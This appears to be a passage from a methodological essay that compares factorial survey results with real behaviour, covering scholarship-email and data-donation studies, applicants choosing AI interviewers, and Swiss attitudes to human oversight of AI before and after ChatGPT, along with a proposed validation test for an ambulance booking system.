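Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, argue that a good validation study keeps the people, the setting and the wording the same and changes only whether it measures an intention or an act. They randomly divided 280 students at the University of Mannheim into two groups. One group received an email, apparently sent by mistake, telling a stranger that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other group saw a picture of the email in a survey and said how likely they were to point out the mistake.

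In 66.5 per cent of the survey answers, students said they would definitely reply, but only 37.9 per cent actually replied. Both groups responded more readily when the scholarship was worth €897 a month than when it was worth €100, and neither responded detectably differently to German and Arabic names. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that researchers can use surveys to infer what influences behaviour, but not how common that behaviour is.

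The agreement is looser than that conclusion suggests. The larger scholarship raised real replies by 20 points, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 38. In the survey, it raised the stated likelihood by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10, where the average was already 8.94 and could rise little further. Both effects were in the same direction, but with 140 people in each group the comparison can show little more.

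*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a Hungarian study that compared people's stated willingness to donate their social media data to research with whether they later did so. In 2022, members of an online panel rated twelve imaginary requests for their data. Nine months later, the researchers made a real request. Of the 769 people eligible, 62 per cent consented and 21 per cent donated. The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28, so willingness accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in who donated. About 35 per cent of people who had given the highest score donated, compared with about 8 per cent of those who had given a zero.

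Part of the gap between stated willingness and donation was practical, since another 24 per cent started the upload and gave up. This may be why education mattered a good deal to donation but made no significant difference to stated willingness. The predicted chance of donating was below 10 per cent for the least educated and above 30 per cent for graduates.

Kmetty and Stefkovics compared respondents' characteristics, such as education and personality, and found that those predicting willingness differed from those predicting donation. But they made one real request rather than randomising several versions, so they could not test whether a higher payment or a shorter task raises donations as much as the vignettes implied. Willingness in the highest-payment vignettes, which were closest to the real offer, predicted how far people got towards donating slightly better than average willingness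 across all twelve did, which hints that the features mattered.

### Strong norms and costly acts

Möller and Petzold (2026), in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 validation studies to explain these mixed results. They classified each study by how strongly social norms favour one response and how much acting demands of people. Where norms were weak or acting demanded little, vignettes often identified which factors influence behaviour, although they overstated how many people would act. Where norms were strong and acting demanded a lot, as in hiring and in companies' compliance with regulations, vignettes misrepresented both the factors and the number of people who would act.

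Petzold and Wolbring had earlier sketched the reasoning that the approved answer is easy to give in a survey. People tend to follow a norm in both the survey and life when it is easy to act on, as with replying to an email, but only in the survey when acting on it is hard. Where there is no norm, they have no reason to hide what they would do. Couples' decisions about moving house are one example. *A Comparison of Factorial and Traditional Population Surveys* compared these decisions in vignettes and in a long-running German household survey, and Petzold and Wolbring count the comparison among the clear successes.

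Two of the results above fit this account badly. Petzold and Wolbring put the Swiss votes among situations with few norms, but Hainmueller and colleagues note that the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and they expected strong pressure to hide it. Voting for an applicant is easy, so by this account people should have followed the norm both in the survey and at the ballot box, but they discriminated in both. In the German hiring study, no obvious norm stops an employer from having a view on applicants who dropped out of college, yet the survey estimate of that effect was wrong too. It is also fairly easy to find a pattern when sorting 16 studies into a few groups after their results are known. The account is a useful rule of thumb, but nobody seems to have tested it on new cases.

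Its implications for AI depend on the question. There is probably a norm in favour of human control, since Britons strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone. How much people give up by acting on that norm varies. The cases below are invented.

| What a resident might do | Cost of insisting on a supervisor | What the account predicts for a survey |
|---|---|---|
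| Vote on whether the ambulance service may use an unchecked AI | A few minutes | Finds the features that matter, but overstates support for supervision |
| Agree to a higher local tax that pays for supervisors | Money every year | May be wrong about both |
| Wait longer so that a supervisor can approve a non-urgent booking | Time and discomfort | May be wrong about both |

The question "Should ambulance services be allowed to do this?" is closest to the vote, so Möller and Petzold's account gives some reason to trust the estimated effects of attributes on that kind of judgment. It gives much less reason to trust findings about whether people would put up with the delay that supervision brings. The studies they reviewed cover hiring, deviant behaviour, moving, corporate compliance and digital privacy, so applying their account to AI is an extrapolation.

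### Choosing an AI interviewer

The closest evidence about AI comes from recruitment. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment strongly preferred systems in which a human decides. But when real applicants could choose who interviewed them, most chose an AI interviewer.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that 67,056 applications entered the experiment and 53,660 were assigned to a human or the AI, which leaves about 13,400 with a choice. Nearly four in five of the applicants given a choice picked the AI (eWeek, *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*).

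The two findings are consistent because the AI only conducted the interviews. In every group, human recruiters judged the results and decided whom to hire. That arrangement resembles the one Wang and colleagues' respondents liked best, in which the AI assists and a person decides. The finding that most applicants prefer AI interviewers therefore doesn't show that they don't mind who makes the decision.

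The real choice also involved speed, which none of the survey's six attributes described. Applicants could book an AI interview sooner, and the researchers suggested convenience as one reason for its popularity. Applicants chose it even though they rated the AI as less natural than a person and about 7 per cent of its interviews had technical problems. A conjoint experiment can estimate an attribute's effect correctly and still fail to predict a choice if an omitted attribute outweighs it. For the ambulance survey, the obvious candidate for such an attribute is waiting time.

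A choice of this kind doesn't show approval either. An applicant who needs a job quickly may take the earlier interview and still think that firms should not use AI. The preference for a human can also persist when it costs money. In the German experiment with paid tasks, many students gave up money to have a human expert do a serious task.

People can also be wrong about which features drive their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Each person judged 15 pairs of emails that varied in urgency, writing effort, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked the four features and put urgency first. Urgency was unrelated to their choices, while effort correlated at 0.60 with how often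 they wanted help.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion, because effort came a close second in the rankings, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. Weights taken from the rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of choices and those taken from the choices predicted 61.3 per cent, so neither set predicted choices well. The choices were also hypothetical, since no AI drafted anything. The study therefore compares two kinds of survey answer, and its results favour the factorial kind. Showing people systems with and without supervision is likely to be a better guide than asking them whether supervision matters to them.

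### A check for the ambulance survey

The ambulance service could test its own survey on routine patient transport, where mistakes do little harm. For a few months, it would randomly assign callers to a booking system whose output a supervisor approves or to one that nobody checks. It would tell callers which system they had, let them wait longer for a human operator instead, and count how many switch. Other callers, also picked at random, would read the same descriptions and say whether they would switch. The descriptions given to real callers would have to be true, so the service would need to run some bookings unchecked.

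The test needs a lot of callers. With 2,000 in the real group and 2,000 in the survey group, each split evenly between the two systems, the effect of supervision has a standard error of at most about 0.022 in each group. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.032, so the service could reliably detect a gap of about 9 percentage points. With 140 people in each group, as in the email study, it could reliably detect only a gap of more than 30 points. Small validation studies can therefore report agreement between survey and behaviour because they had too few people to detect a disagreement.

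To test whether people act on their stated judgments about what an AI service should be allowed to do, researchers could invite survey respondents to reply to a real public consultation some weeks later and see whether those who objected most strongly do so.

### Before and after ChatGPT

A survey that matches behaviour today may be out of date in a year. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and to 1,488 others in the summer of 2023. Respondents judged how acceptable it would be for an AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share of answers calling the AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and average acceptance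 fell significantly for at least four of them.

The researchers also asked who should make each decision.

| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human, with advice from an AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Baumann and colleagues describe this as a greater demand for human oversight. People did want more human control, but support fell for the option closest to "a supervisor must approve", and more people wanted to keep AI out of the decision altogether. A conjoint experiment in which every profile contains an AI would miss that change unless it also asked whether each system is acceptable at all, or included a profile without AI.

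The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. The two samples came from different people, seventeen months apart, and there was no comparison group that had not heard of ChatGPT. Swiss newspapers also wrote far more about AI in that period. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among graduates and fell among people with less education, so an opt-in panel full of graduates would have missed much of the change.

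As in the validation studies, the ranking of uses held up better than the level of acceptance. In both years, respondents were least willing to accept AI for releasing prisoners, ending therapy and hiring. But the researchers did not randomise any feature of the systems, so we cannot tell whether the effect of adding a supervisor changed. A change over time is therefore another possible reason why human involvement mattered so little in the British permit experiment of 2019 and so much in the hiring experiment published in 2026.

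Attitudes might also shift quickly after an accident. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites a review by Jussupow and colleagues reporting that a single visible failure damages trust in an AI disproportionately. If an ambulance service measures acceptance before it launches an AI system, the result may no longer hold once the news reports a first death involving the system.

### Other countries

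There is little evidence on whether the effects hold in other countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI, and that most of the evidence concerns general attitudes and trust. In one study it cites, gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, and national culture played a secondary role. The few studies that ask about preferences directly find meaningful differences between cultures.

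In the military studies, some effects were similar across countries and others were not. Information about targeting mistakes had similar effects in all four countries where researchers tested it. But in the nine-country survey, Britons and Germans rated an AI that finds supply routes clearly above one that identifies targets, while people in Taiwan rated the two almost the same. If that gap reflects distance from harm, a British estimate of the effect of distance would be badly wrong for Taiwan.

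Acceptance can also differ within one country. In the Swiss survey, French speakers accepted AI less than German speakers did, and their acceptance of medical uses fell significantly between the two waves. An ambulance service in Geneva that wanted to rely on a survey from Zurich should first repeat it with local residents, using the same profiles, and compare the attributes' effects as well as average acceptance. The word "supervisor" may also need pretesting in each language, because respondents in one place may picture someone with more authority than respondents in another do.
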